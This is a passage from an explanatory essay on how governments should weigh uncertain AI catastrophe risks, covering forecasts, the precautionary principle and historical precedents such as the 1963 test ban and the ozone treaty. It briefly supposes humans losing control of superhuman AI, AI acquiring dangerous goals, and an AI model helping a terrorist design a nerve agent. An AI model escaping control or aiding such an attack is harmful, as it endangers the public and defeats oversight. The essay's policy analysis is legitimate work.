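A related complaint is that if vast losses count in full, tiny probabilities can justify anything. If each life is valued at $1 million, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing all eight billion people is an expected loss of $8 billion a year. People could think of dozens of such dangers and demand billions to prevent each one. They could also invent dangers from holding AI back, such as a pandemic that only a more advanced AI could have stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in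 God because even a minute chance of eternal reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, rejects the comparison. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he points to the median of 5% in the 2023 survey and says that probabilities of that size are nothing like those in Pascal's wager. The argument also works with losses that are finite but unacceptable.

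Bengio's reply would hold even for much lower estimates. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year, and few people dismiss that target as a form of Pascal's wager. But the regulators can study pumps, valves and past failures, while the AI figures are opinions. The uncertainty about the probability is therefore a stronger objection than the comparison to Pascal's wager.

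### The value of waiting

When the probability is unknown, a government can often learn more by waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the chance to learn has value, and that an irreversible decision eliminates that chance.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous, and researchers will know for certain in a few years. A rule against it would cost $10 billion before then and $20 billion afterwards. If the technology is dangerous and unrestricted, it will do $50 billion of harm before researchers know and $150 billion afterwards.

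A government that acts now pays $10 billion, and pays the other $20 billion later only if the danger turns out to be real. With a 20% chance of danger, its expected cost is $14 billion. A government that waits pays nothing if the technology is safe. If the technology is dangerous, the country suffers $50 billion of harm and then pays $20 billion for the rule, so the expected cost of waiting is 20% of $70 billion, also $14 billion.

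The tie depends on the government being able to repeal the rule and stop the harm. If it can't do one or the other, the expected costs change:

| | The government can repeal the rule | The rule is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm can be stopped** | Act now: $14 billion. Wait: $14 billion | Act now: $30 billion. Wait: $14 billion |
| **The harm is permanent** | Act now: $14 billion. Wait: $40 billion | Act now: $30 billion. Wait: $40 billion |

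A government has reason to wait when a rule is permanent, because it may later learn that it spent the money for nothing, and reason to act early when the harm is permanent, because it would learn the answer too late to use it. Never acting has an expected cost of $40 billion in every case, so a government that compared only "now" with "never" would always act now. In the top right case, that would waste $16 billion.

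AI policies fall in different parts of this table. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies, so any harm from the release may be permanent. A government can easily repeal a duty to report incidents. A long halt to AI development would also cause irreversible harm, because lifting it would not bring back patients who died waiting for a drug it had delayed.

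Waiting is also worthwhile only if somebody is learning in the meantime and the government can act promptly on what they find. Bengio points out that laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take years to set up, while nobody knows when AI will match human experts. In the example, a government that needed several more years to bring in the rule would also suffer part of the $150 billion of later harm.

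### Are the estimates good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should not base policy on the probabilities in the first table. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and one expert's estimate of 10% is a weak one. A forecaster could persuade a sceptic by citing similar past events, a reliable theory, or a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these can justify an estimate of the chance of human extinction by AI.

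Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, but no past event closely resembles losing control of a superhuman AI. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from large asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones happen, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics for estimating the risk from AI.

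A forecaster's good record doesn't help much either in judging their estimates of rare risks, because ordinary scoring barely penalises exaggerating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet with a standard scoring method, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in their scores.

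That figure is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. About 100,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, and about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates rare risks in general, though someone who is good at predicting dam failures may still be bad at predicting the effects of AI.

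Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want to restrict AI must prove their case.

The early results of the 2022 tournament support their doubts about track records. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and participants' accuracy on these was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

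However, both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that if any estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do. Faster progress need not lead to catastrophe, but the 2026 panel thought it would make one about five times as likely by 2050. The superforecasters may have put extinction at 0.38% partly because they expected AI to improve slowly.

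Bengio agrees that nobody has a reliable quantitative model. He would treat surveys of experts somewhat like economists' long-term predictions, as an important signal but not enough to decide policy. He relies more on the argument that AI more capable than humans is plausible, that it could acquire dangerous goals (most simply because a person gives it some), and that nobody knows how to guarantee control of it. Because so much is at stake, he thinks people who say there is nothing to worry about should have to provide very strong evidence, a version of the precautionary principle.

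Bengio also defends the surveys by arguing that experts' intuitions draw on their understanding of the world. This argument is weaker. Intuition is most trustworthy when people make many similar judgments and learn how each one turned out, as chess players and firefighters do, but nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophes.

The main disagreement is over whether the burden of proof falls on those who would build AI, as Bengio holds, or on those who would restrict it, as Narayanan and Kapoor hold. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI proves to be a "normal technology" like electricity. But they also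 say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event and fails their own test.

How much the quality of the risk estimates matters depends on the policy. A reporting rule that cost $20 million a year and removed 1% of the chance of a $1 trillion loss would break even if that chance were 0.2% a year, so supporters need only a rough argument that the danger is real. A halt to AI development that cost $500 billion a year would break even only if the chance were 50% a year, even if the halt eliminated the risk. Someone who wants a halt has to argue either that the danger is very likely or that the loss would be far greater, as human extinction would be. Both arguments depend heavily on the quality of the estimates.

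### Writing the disaster before estimating it

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to get better estimates. They think AI risk is hard to estimate because nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone say how likely each event is. People also tend to assume that the worst event in history is the worst that can happen.

Their model is an exercise in the US terrorism insurance programme, in which insurers receive a detailed account of an imaginary attack and estimate what they would have to pay. One example is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed and direction specified.

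For AI, one group would write a step-by-step scenario. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent from cheap ingredients, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through the New York subway. A separate group of experienced insurance underwriters would estimate the scenario's probability and cost. The first group would publish the results and write another scenario, gradually adding to the list of dangers people have thought about.

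Suppose the imagined disasters happen at a rate of *λ* a year and cost *ξ* on average, so the expected yearly loss is *λξ*. An analyst who looks only at history might still notice a fraction *π* of them by chance, and would underestimate the yearly loss by *(1 − π)λξ*. If the rate is 1% a year, the average cost is $500 billion and *π* is 40%, the underestimate is $3 billion a year.

Carpenter and colleagues also worry about the opposite mistake, which they call hyperanxiety. A single inflated estimate could push the total past the point where a regulator would ban or delay AI. This is more likely early on, when there are few other estimates to dilute it. They rely on keeping the two groups separate to prevent this, since underwriters who did not write a frightening story are freer to say it will almost certainly never happen.

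That may not be enough, because vivid detail can make a story seem more likely. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people thought a Californian earthquake causing a flood that drowned over 1,000 people was more likely than a flood drowning over 1,000 people anywhere in North America, from any cause. Experienced underwriters might be less prone to this mistake, but Carpenter and colleagues have not yet tested this. In their main calculation, the errors in the underwriters' loss estimates are random and cancel out on average. If most of the errors lean the same way, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, adding more scenarios won't correct them.

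The Atlanta exercise is also only a partial precedent. Insurers are asked to estimate what an attack would cost, which they can work out from property values and wind patterns, but not how likely it is. For AI, the likelihood is harder to estimate than the cost, and underwriters have no more data on it than anyone else.

The scenarios could be useful even without good probabilities. In the subway example, the plan depends on getting the model to design the poison and on finding a laboratory to make it in. A developer could watch for such requests and alert the authorities, who could check laboratories for the ingredients. If those checks are cheap, a government can justify them whether the yearly chance of such an attack is 1% or 0.01%.

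## Precaution and the cost of inaction

When nobody can agree on how likely a catastrophe is, a government may want a rule that doesn't depend on knowing the probability. The best-known is the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to leave a serious threat unregulated. Supporters of AI rules also argue that doing nothing will do more harm in the long run than acting now. Opponents argue similarly that regulation will forfeit cures and a military lead.

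### Versions of the precautionary principle

The principle has a precursor in West German environmental policy of the 1970s. At least fourteen international documents contain some version of it, by a count that Sunstein cites in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The versions demand very different things:

| Version | Example | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty does not excuse inaction | Rio Declaration, 1992 | A government may not put off affordable safety rules just because experts disagree about the danger |
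| Rules must include a margin of safety | US Clean Air Act | A government sets limits stricter than the proven harm requires |
| The proponent must prove safety | Wingspread Declaration, 1998 | A developer may not release a model before showing that it is safe |

Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". A government can still postpone a rule because it would cost too much or wouldn't work. Few people in the AI debate would object to this version of the precautionary principle, but it leaves most of their arguments unsettled.

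A margin of safety is more demanding, and it requires something to measure. Under the Clean Air Act, American regulators can cap the concentration of lead in the air below the level at which doctors agree that lead does harm. An appeals court upheld this approach in 1980. Nobody has a comparable scale for the danger of an AI model, and laws such as SB 53 use computing thresholds as a rough substitute.

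Scientists, officials, lawyers and environmental activists wrote the Wingspread Declaration at a meeting in Wisconsin. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. American drug law has worked much the same way since 1962. In May 2026 some Trump administration officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), an opinion article criticizing the administration's change of direction.

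Such proof would be much harder to provide for AI than for drugs. A company needs about 30,000 uses without serious harm to be 95% confident that its product causes such harm in fewer than one use in 10,000. Drug companies get part of this evidence from trials on thousands of patients, and more from reports collected after the drug goes on sale. An AI developer can put 30,000 dangerous questions to a model in an afternoon, but it can't run 30,000 realistic trials of whether the model would help somebody start a pandemic. Regulators would therefore have to accept weaker evidence of safety or impose what amounts to a ban.

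### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Suppose a rule requires a government to prevent anything that might seriously harm people's health until somebody proves it safe. The government can't allow a powerful new AI model, which might help to cause a pandemic, but it can't block the model either, because that might delay a vaccine. A compromise, such as a year of testing, carries some of both risks, so the rule forbids every option.

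Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so the deaths a technology might cause weigh more heavily than the deaths it might prevent. They also worry more about unfamiliar dangers and tend to think of nature as benign, so a patient who dies of cancer because a treatment came too late seems to have died of natural causes. Sunstein says some people exploit these tendencies deliberately, and gives the example of European farmers who appeal to precaution against American competitors that grow genetically modified crops.

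James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, makes a similar point about AI in *Rules for Robots*. He urges governments to accept that they face trade-offs.

Defenders of the principle can reply that it applies to new activities and not to the rules that restrict them. This would end the paralysis, but only by ignoring the people the rules harm, which is what Sunstein objects to. His objection is convincing against the Wingspread version if regulators take that version literally. It is weak against the Rio version, and Sunstein accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation. He also cites a collection of cases in which governments responded too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos.

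### A narrower principle for catastrophes

Sunstein offered no replacement in 2003, but he did in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), where he defends milder and stronger forms of precaution against catastrophes. In the mildest form, regulators count the full expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe instead of ignoring it. They might also pay somewhat more than the expected loss to eliminate the danger, as people do when they buy insurance. If they can't assign probabilities at all, they may follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He still wants them to consider what a precaution costs and what new dangers it creates.

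For example, suppose that unrestricted AI could at worst kill a billion people, while a testing rule could at worst waste $50 billion. Maximin favours the testing rule, however unlikely the billion deaths are.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that maximin makes sense only under three conditions, which he took from John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. With AI, people disagree most about the condition on gains, since someone who expects AI to cure most cancers will not be content with what caution guarantees.

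Maximin also fails if caution could itself end in catastrophe. For example, a halt to AI development might leave the world defenceless against a new pathogen that killed a billion people. If the worst outcomes of both options were equally bad, maximin could not choose between them. Neil Manson, another philosopher, argued in 2002 that people can nearly always imagine a catastrophe that a precaution might cause. Regulators can break the tie by dismissing one of the catastrophes as too far-fetched, but that is a rough judgment of probability, and they turned to maximin because they did not trust themselves to make one.

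This judgment is easier for some policies than for others. It is hard to imagine how requiring developers to test their models and report accidents could kill a billion people, but easier to imagine how a worldwide halt lasting decades could. Sunstein's narrower principle therefore supports testing and reporting fairly well, but gives little guidance on a halt.

### Precaution as a way of investigating

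Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, thinks that critics go wrong when they treat precaution as a rule for making decisions. In *Risk, Precaution and Science* (2007), he defends it as a way of investigating dangers that ordinary risk assessment can't handle. Ordinary assessment needs a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. Stirling keeps the word "risk" for cases where both are available, and distinguishes three other conditions:

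- uncertainty, when people know what might happen but not how likely it is
- ambiguity, when they disagree about which outcomes matter or how to describe them
- ignorance, when they don't know what might happen

AI involves three kinds of uncertainty. Experts can describe an engineered pandemic in detail but can't say how likely AI is to cause one. They disagree about what would count as damage to democracy. And there are presumably dangers nobody has thought of yet, which is why Carpenter and colleagues want people to keep writing scenarios.

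In these conditions, Stirling wants officials to consider a wider range of options, including alternatives to the technology, and to examine its claimed benefits as closely as its possible harms. He also wants them to consult people outside the industry and to keep monitoring a product after approving it. None of this obliges a government to ban anything, so it avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes. But it offers little help to a legislator who has to vote next week, and a company that wants delay can always ask for a broader inquiry. For AI, Stirling's approach mostly supports laws that produce information, such as requirements for outside testing.

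### A line credited to Kennedy

In a famous quotation on the cost of inaction, John F. Kennedy supposedly said that a programme of action has risks and costs, but far smaller ones than the "long range risks and costs of comfortable inaction". WIST (2004), an online collection of quotations, labels the line "Attributed" and gives no source. Rowan Simpson's *Comfortable Inaction* adds that Kennedy reportedly said it in Washington on May 12, 1961, at a convention of the liberal group Americans for Democratic Action, but cites nothing. The wording differs slightly between the two pages.

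The convention did take place. *Today's Social Revolution* (1961), a press release from Senator Hubert H. Humphrey's office, shows that Humphrey spoke there on May 13. But Kennedy was probably in Florida. HistoryCentral's *May 1961- President Kennedy's Schedule* has him flying to West Palm Beach on May 11 and returning to Washington on May 15, and lists only a round of golf for May 12. The American Presidency Project's *John F. Kennedy*, a list of his presidential documents, has no entry for May 12 or 13.

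No publicly available speech, letter or recording appears to contain the line, so it is best described as attributed to Kennedy. It is also missing from the JFK Library's *John F. Kennedy Quotations*, though that is only a selection. Kennedy could have sent the convention a written message that the archive never collected. There seems to be no documented case of an official using the line to argue for a particular policy.

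President Kennedy told the United Nations in September 1961 that the risks of disarmament "pale in comparison" to those of an unlimited arms race, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). In his *American University Commencement Address* of June 10, 1963, he admitted that no treaty could give absolute security against cheating. But he said a well-enforced treaty that served both sides' interests could offer "far more security and far fewer risks" than an uncontrolled arms race.

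He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. When he announced the agreement on television on July 26, he called it "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race", according to the Raab Collection, a dealer in historical documents.

He argued differently about radioactive fallout in the same speech, *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The number of children who would get cancer from fallout might seem small next to natural hazards, he said, but this was "not a statistical issue", and the loss of even one life should concern everyone. If governments consistently followed this advice not to weigh the numbers, they would run into Sunstein's problem, because stopping the tests might also have led to deaths if it had weakened American defences.

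### The 1963 test ban

The test ban was only partly a case of regulation before harm. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the expected force. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The larger danger was that fallout would cause cancers around the world. Scientists disagreed about how many, but they could measure people's exposure. From 1958, researchers in St. Louis collected baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that nuclear tests spread and the body stores in bone.

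Talks on a nuclear test ban began in May 1955 (JFK+50, *JFK Announced Nuclear Test Ban Agreement 52 Years Ago Tonight*, 2015). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, carrying out 31 tests in 90 days, and the United States soon did the same.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy more worried about nuclear war and less worried about Soviet superiority, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*. In March 1963 he said he feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Norman Cousins, a writer and peace activist, encouraged him to make a speech that would change the mood. Kennedy and his speechwriter Ted Sorensen hid its contents from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last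 moment, in case officials there tried to stop it.

In the speech, Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained, according to American University's *60th Anniversary of Kennedy Commencement Speech*. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the treaty in only 12 days and initialled it on July 25.

The negotiators finished so quickly partly because they left out the hardest problem, which was verifying a ban on underground tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but underground tests could look like earthquakes. The United States had wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

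Opponents, including the physicist Edward Teller, thought the treaty would hold back American work on missile defence and let the Soviet Union gain an advantage. Kennedy responded by limiting the harm if the treaty proved to be a mistake. Real Time 1960s reported that he said on August 1 that the United States planned to continue testing underground. He also promised to keep the weapons laboratories ready to resume other tests. The treaty itself let a country withdraw on three months' notice if its supreme interests were in danger. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

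The treaty sharply reduced fallout, although France and China did not sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. It did much less to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

Kennedy had compared the treaty with an unlimited arms race, but most of the arms race continued after the treaty was signed. A fairer comparison would have been between an arms race with fallout and one with much less. The treaty was still clearly worthwhile by that standard, because the United States gave up so little.

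Kennedy's forecast about the spread of nuclear weapons is harder to judge. Only six or seven countries had them by 1975. The test ban and the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 may have stopped others from acquiring them, or Kennedy may have overestimated the danger. As with the mayor's levee, the absence of a disaster is consistent with both explanations.

In November 1963 Kennedy said that arms control was above all for children and grandchildren, who "have no lobby in Washington". Scientists could measure the strontium in children's teeth, which gave parents a reason to lobby for them. Nobody can yet measure exposure to the risk of an AI catastrophe in this way.

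### What the comparison leaves out

The Kennedy line compares the cost of acting with the cost of doing nothing. That comparison can justify acting only if someone has estimated both costs and how much of the loss the action would prevent. If doing nothing means an expected loss of $100 billion, a $20 billion rule that prevents only a tenth of that loss saves $10 billion, half of what it costs.

The cost of a rule, including any harm it causes, should be compared with the part of the expected loss that the rule would prevent. Someone who shows only that action costs less than inaction has compared the rule's cost with the whole expected loss, including the part that would occur anyway.

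It is also unclear which choice counts as inaction. According to Simpson's page, Kennedy used the line to defend costly programmes, including the early stages of the space race. An AI developer could equally describe building a more powerful model as the programme of action and a pause as comfortable inaction.

### Climate change and nuclear power

Both sides have used the argument about climate change. In March 2015, before the Paris climate agreement, US secretary of state John Kerry said that clean energy was "far more affordable than paying for the consequence of climate change later", according to the science magazine Eos. In the BMJ's *"I head to Glasgow an optimist"* (2021), Kerry, by then the US climate envoy, said that inaction would cost far more than action in every way.

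Economists have tried to estimate both costs for climate change. The *Stern Review* (2006), a report for the British government, put the cost of inaction at 5% or more of the world's output every year and the cost of action at about 1%. But much of the damage lies far in the future, so its value today depends on the discount rate. At 1.4% a year, close to the rate in the review, $1 trillion of damage in a century is worth about $249 billion now. At 5%, nearer to the market returns that the economist William Nordhaus preferred, it is worth about $7.6 billion. People who accept the same forecast of damage can therefore still disagree about whether inaction costs more than action.

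President Trump reversed the comparison in June 2017, when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris agreement. He said that the country could lose 2.7 million jobs by 2025 under the agreement, which would lower global temperatures by only 0.2°C by 2100. Unlike Kerry's statements, this argument addresses how much loss the agreement would prevent. But the consultancy that produced the jobs figure said its study was not a cost-benefit analysis of the agreement. Researchers at MIT, whose work was the apparent source of the temperature figure, said the figure measured only what Paris added to countries' earlier pledges. The effect would be several times larger compared with no pledges at all.

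Nuclear power has had a similar dispute. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel told the German parliament that Fukushima had changed her view of nuclear energy, because it showed that even an advanced country could not fully control the risks. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that Japan's reactor shutdowns raised electricity prices, which led people to use less heating. They estimated that the reduced heating caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014, slightly more than the deaths they attributed to the accident, nearly all of which came from the evacuation.

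That comparison is the wrong one for judging the shutdown, which could only prevent a future accident, not the one that had already happened. If there was a one-in-fifty chance of another accident that killed as many people, the shutdown saved about 25 lives in expectation and looks even worse than the study suggests. It looks better only if the next accident could have been far deadlier, perhaps by forcing the evacuation of Tokyo. Its defenders therefore have to estimate that danger, and its critics have to explain why it was negligible.

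### AI and the cures that come late

People who want to regulate AI often point out that government inaction is also a choice. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) compares waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. *The Dual Imperative* (Carvão, 2024) discusses the harm to society from leaving AI unregulated and calls the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. CNAS argued in November 2025 that even an innovation-first policy needs to prepare for automated cyberattacks and loss of control.

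Their opponents say that restraint is the dangerous choice. Marc Andreessen, the investor who later helped to fund Leading the Future, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called the resulting deaths a form of murder. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* reports that Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI would have "countless, revolutionary applications". He warned that restricting it now would paralyse a very promising technology. *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, also describes the greatest risk as "failing to enable AI" to help Americans.

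Andreessen is probably right that a long delay would cost lives. The question is how many, and how many it would save. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent 200,000 deaths a year, and that every year of delay means a year without that benefit. The table shows how far a policy must reduce the chance of a catastrophe to save as many lives as it costs:

| | Catastrophe kills 10 million | Catastrophe kills 1 billion |
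|---|---|---|
| **Six-month delay** (100,000 deaths) | 1 percentage point | 0.01 points |
| **Ten-year halt** (2 million deaths) | 20 points | 0.2 points |

If AI could instead prevent 10 million deaths a year, every figure would be fifty times higher. A six-month delay would then need to cut the chance of the larger catastrophe by half a percentage point to be justified. A ten-year halt would allow 100 million deaths that AI could have prevented, so even eliminating the risk of the smaller catastrophe could never justify it.

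These numbers are invented, but they show which claims need evidence. In October 2025, RAND researchers took a similar approach and explored what would have to be true for different AI precautions to be worth taking. Andreessen's argument is incomplete without an estimate of how long a particular rule would delay medical progress. A requirement to report incidents would hardly delay it. A limit on the largest general-purpose models might, though it could leave smaller drug-design systems unaffected.

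The answer also depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live if humanity survives and spreads through space. He calculated that, on this view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. But he thought speed becomes much more important if only people alive today matter, because many of them would die during a delay. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about a ten-year halt.

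### Losing the lead to China

Andreessen made another version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where he wrote that the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI and the West would not. This is also a form of precaution, because he is asking governments to guard against a severe and uncertain danger without waiting for proof. His manifesto, however, lists the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress.

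The argument needs an estimate of how much a rule would slow American developers relative to their lead. If they are six months ahead and a testing requirement delays them by one month, they are still five months ahead. A year-long unilateral halt would put them behind, unless China also slowed down.

Some people want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI because they expect American developers to be more careful than Chinese ones. But being careful takes time. If developers can never use any of their lead for safety work because every month of it is too valuable to give up, the lead does nothing to make their own models safer.

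## Cases in which governments acted early

Governments dealt with genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer, asteroids and the year-2000 computer bug before any of them had caused mass injury. By contrast, American drug laws followed poisonings, and the 1963 nuclear test ban came after fallout had reached children's teeth.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* explains that people feared bacteria carrying the wrong genes might spread disease or even cancer. No such harm had occurred, and nobody could say how likely it was.

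The researchers themselves proposed a pause. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg led a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the committee asked for a temporary halt to the most dangerous recombinant DNA experiments, a conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research. A letter in *Science* that July argued for the halt. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone complied, and calls the halt the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

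About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days they agreed, though not unanimously, to resume recombinant DNA research under strict rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The NIH turned many of these principles into guidelines in June 1976. On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised debate on banning all such research in the city, including at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The council eventually allowed the research under local rules.

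Most of the burden fell on researchers, who faced delays and needed special laboratories. NIH scientists tested the central fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. As such evidence built up, the NIH relaxed its guidelines, slowly at first and then quickly in the early 1980s. The early changes were slow partly because the 1976 rules had no clear procedure for revising them. The whole effort probably set the research back by two or three years at most.

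This was early action against a danger that turned out to be very small. A two-year delay still matters if it held up medicines such as bacterially produced human insulin, which American regulators approved in 1982. But the scientists could not have known in 1974 how small the danger was, and the rules were easy to loosen once they found out.

The timing also helped. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, most of them relied on public grants, and almost nobody was making money from it. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A few years later, investors would have had a lot to lose from a pause.

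### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. At the time, nobody had observed any loss of ozone.

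*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) is the main source for what followed. DuPont, the largest producer, asked for two or three years to settle the science and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. It lost the argument over spray cans: Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in its sprays in 1975, Oregon banned CFC sprays, and the federal government banned nonessential aerosol uses in 1978. Customers gave up very little, because other sprays worked nearly as well. Most European governments did not follow, and US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American ban.

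By 1983, however, the National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%, which would have given governments good reason to do nothing more. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Meanwhile, the use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam grew by more than their use in aerosols had fallen.

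In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. No model had predicted a loss so large or so fast, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible. The public became alarmed before the cause was settled, since a "hole" in the sky was far more frightening than a declining trend. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production of CFCs by about the end of the century.

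Strong evidence that chlorine was to blame arrived almost immediately afterwards. In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that ozone was also falling over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Two years later, governments agreed to end production by 2000 and to help poorer countries pay for the change.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in 1986 largely for commercial reasons. CFCs had become barely profitable, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them. Nobody would buy the substitutes while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for them. Its customers could accept the higher price. If the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $1, a tenfold increase would add less than 2% to the refrigerator's cost.

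This resembles Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers, except that DuPont, the bootlegger, joined late. Its scientists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but the company shelved them. It changed its mind only when its managers expected strict American rules anyway, and it preferred a slower treaty that also bound its European rivals. *Du Pont*, Greenpeace's critical history of the company, reports that DuPont was still telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis" to justify unilateral regulation. A teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026) raises the question of why DuPont did not promote substitutes in the early 1970s. The main reason was probably that no law yet gave anyone an incentive to buy them.

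The move away from CFCs also proved easier than DuPont had warned. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company had suggested airtight buildings might need to be redesigned to let in breezes if substitutes for the CFCs in air conditioning came too late. But demand for CFCs fell faster than DuPont had expected, and electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning without waiting for its new products.

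The Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that controls on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These health estimates come from models of a world without the treaty, so they are much less certain than the fall in production.

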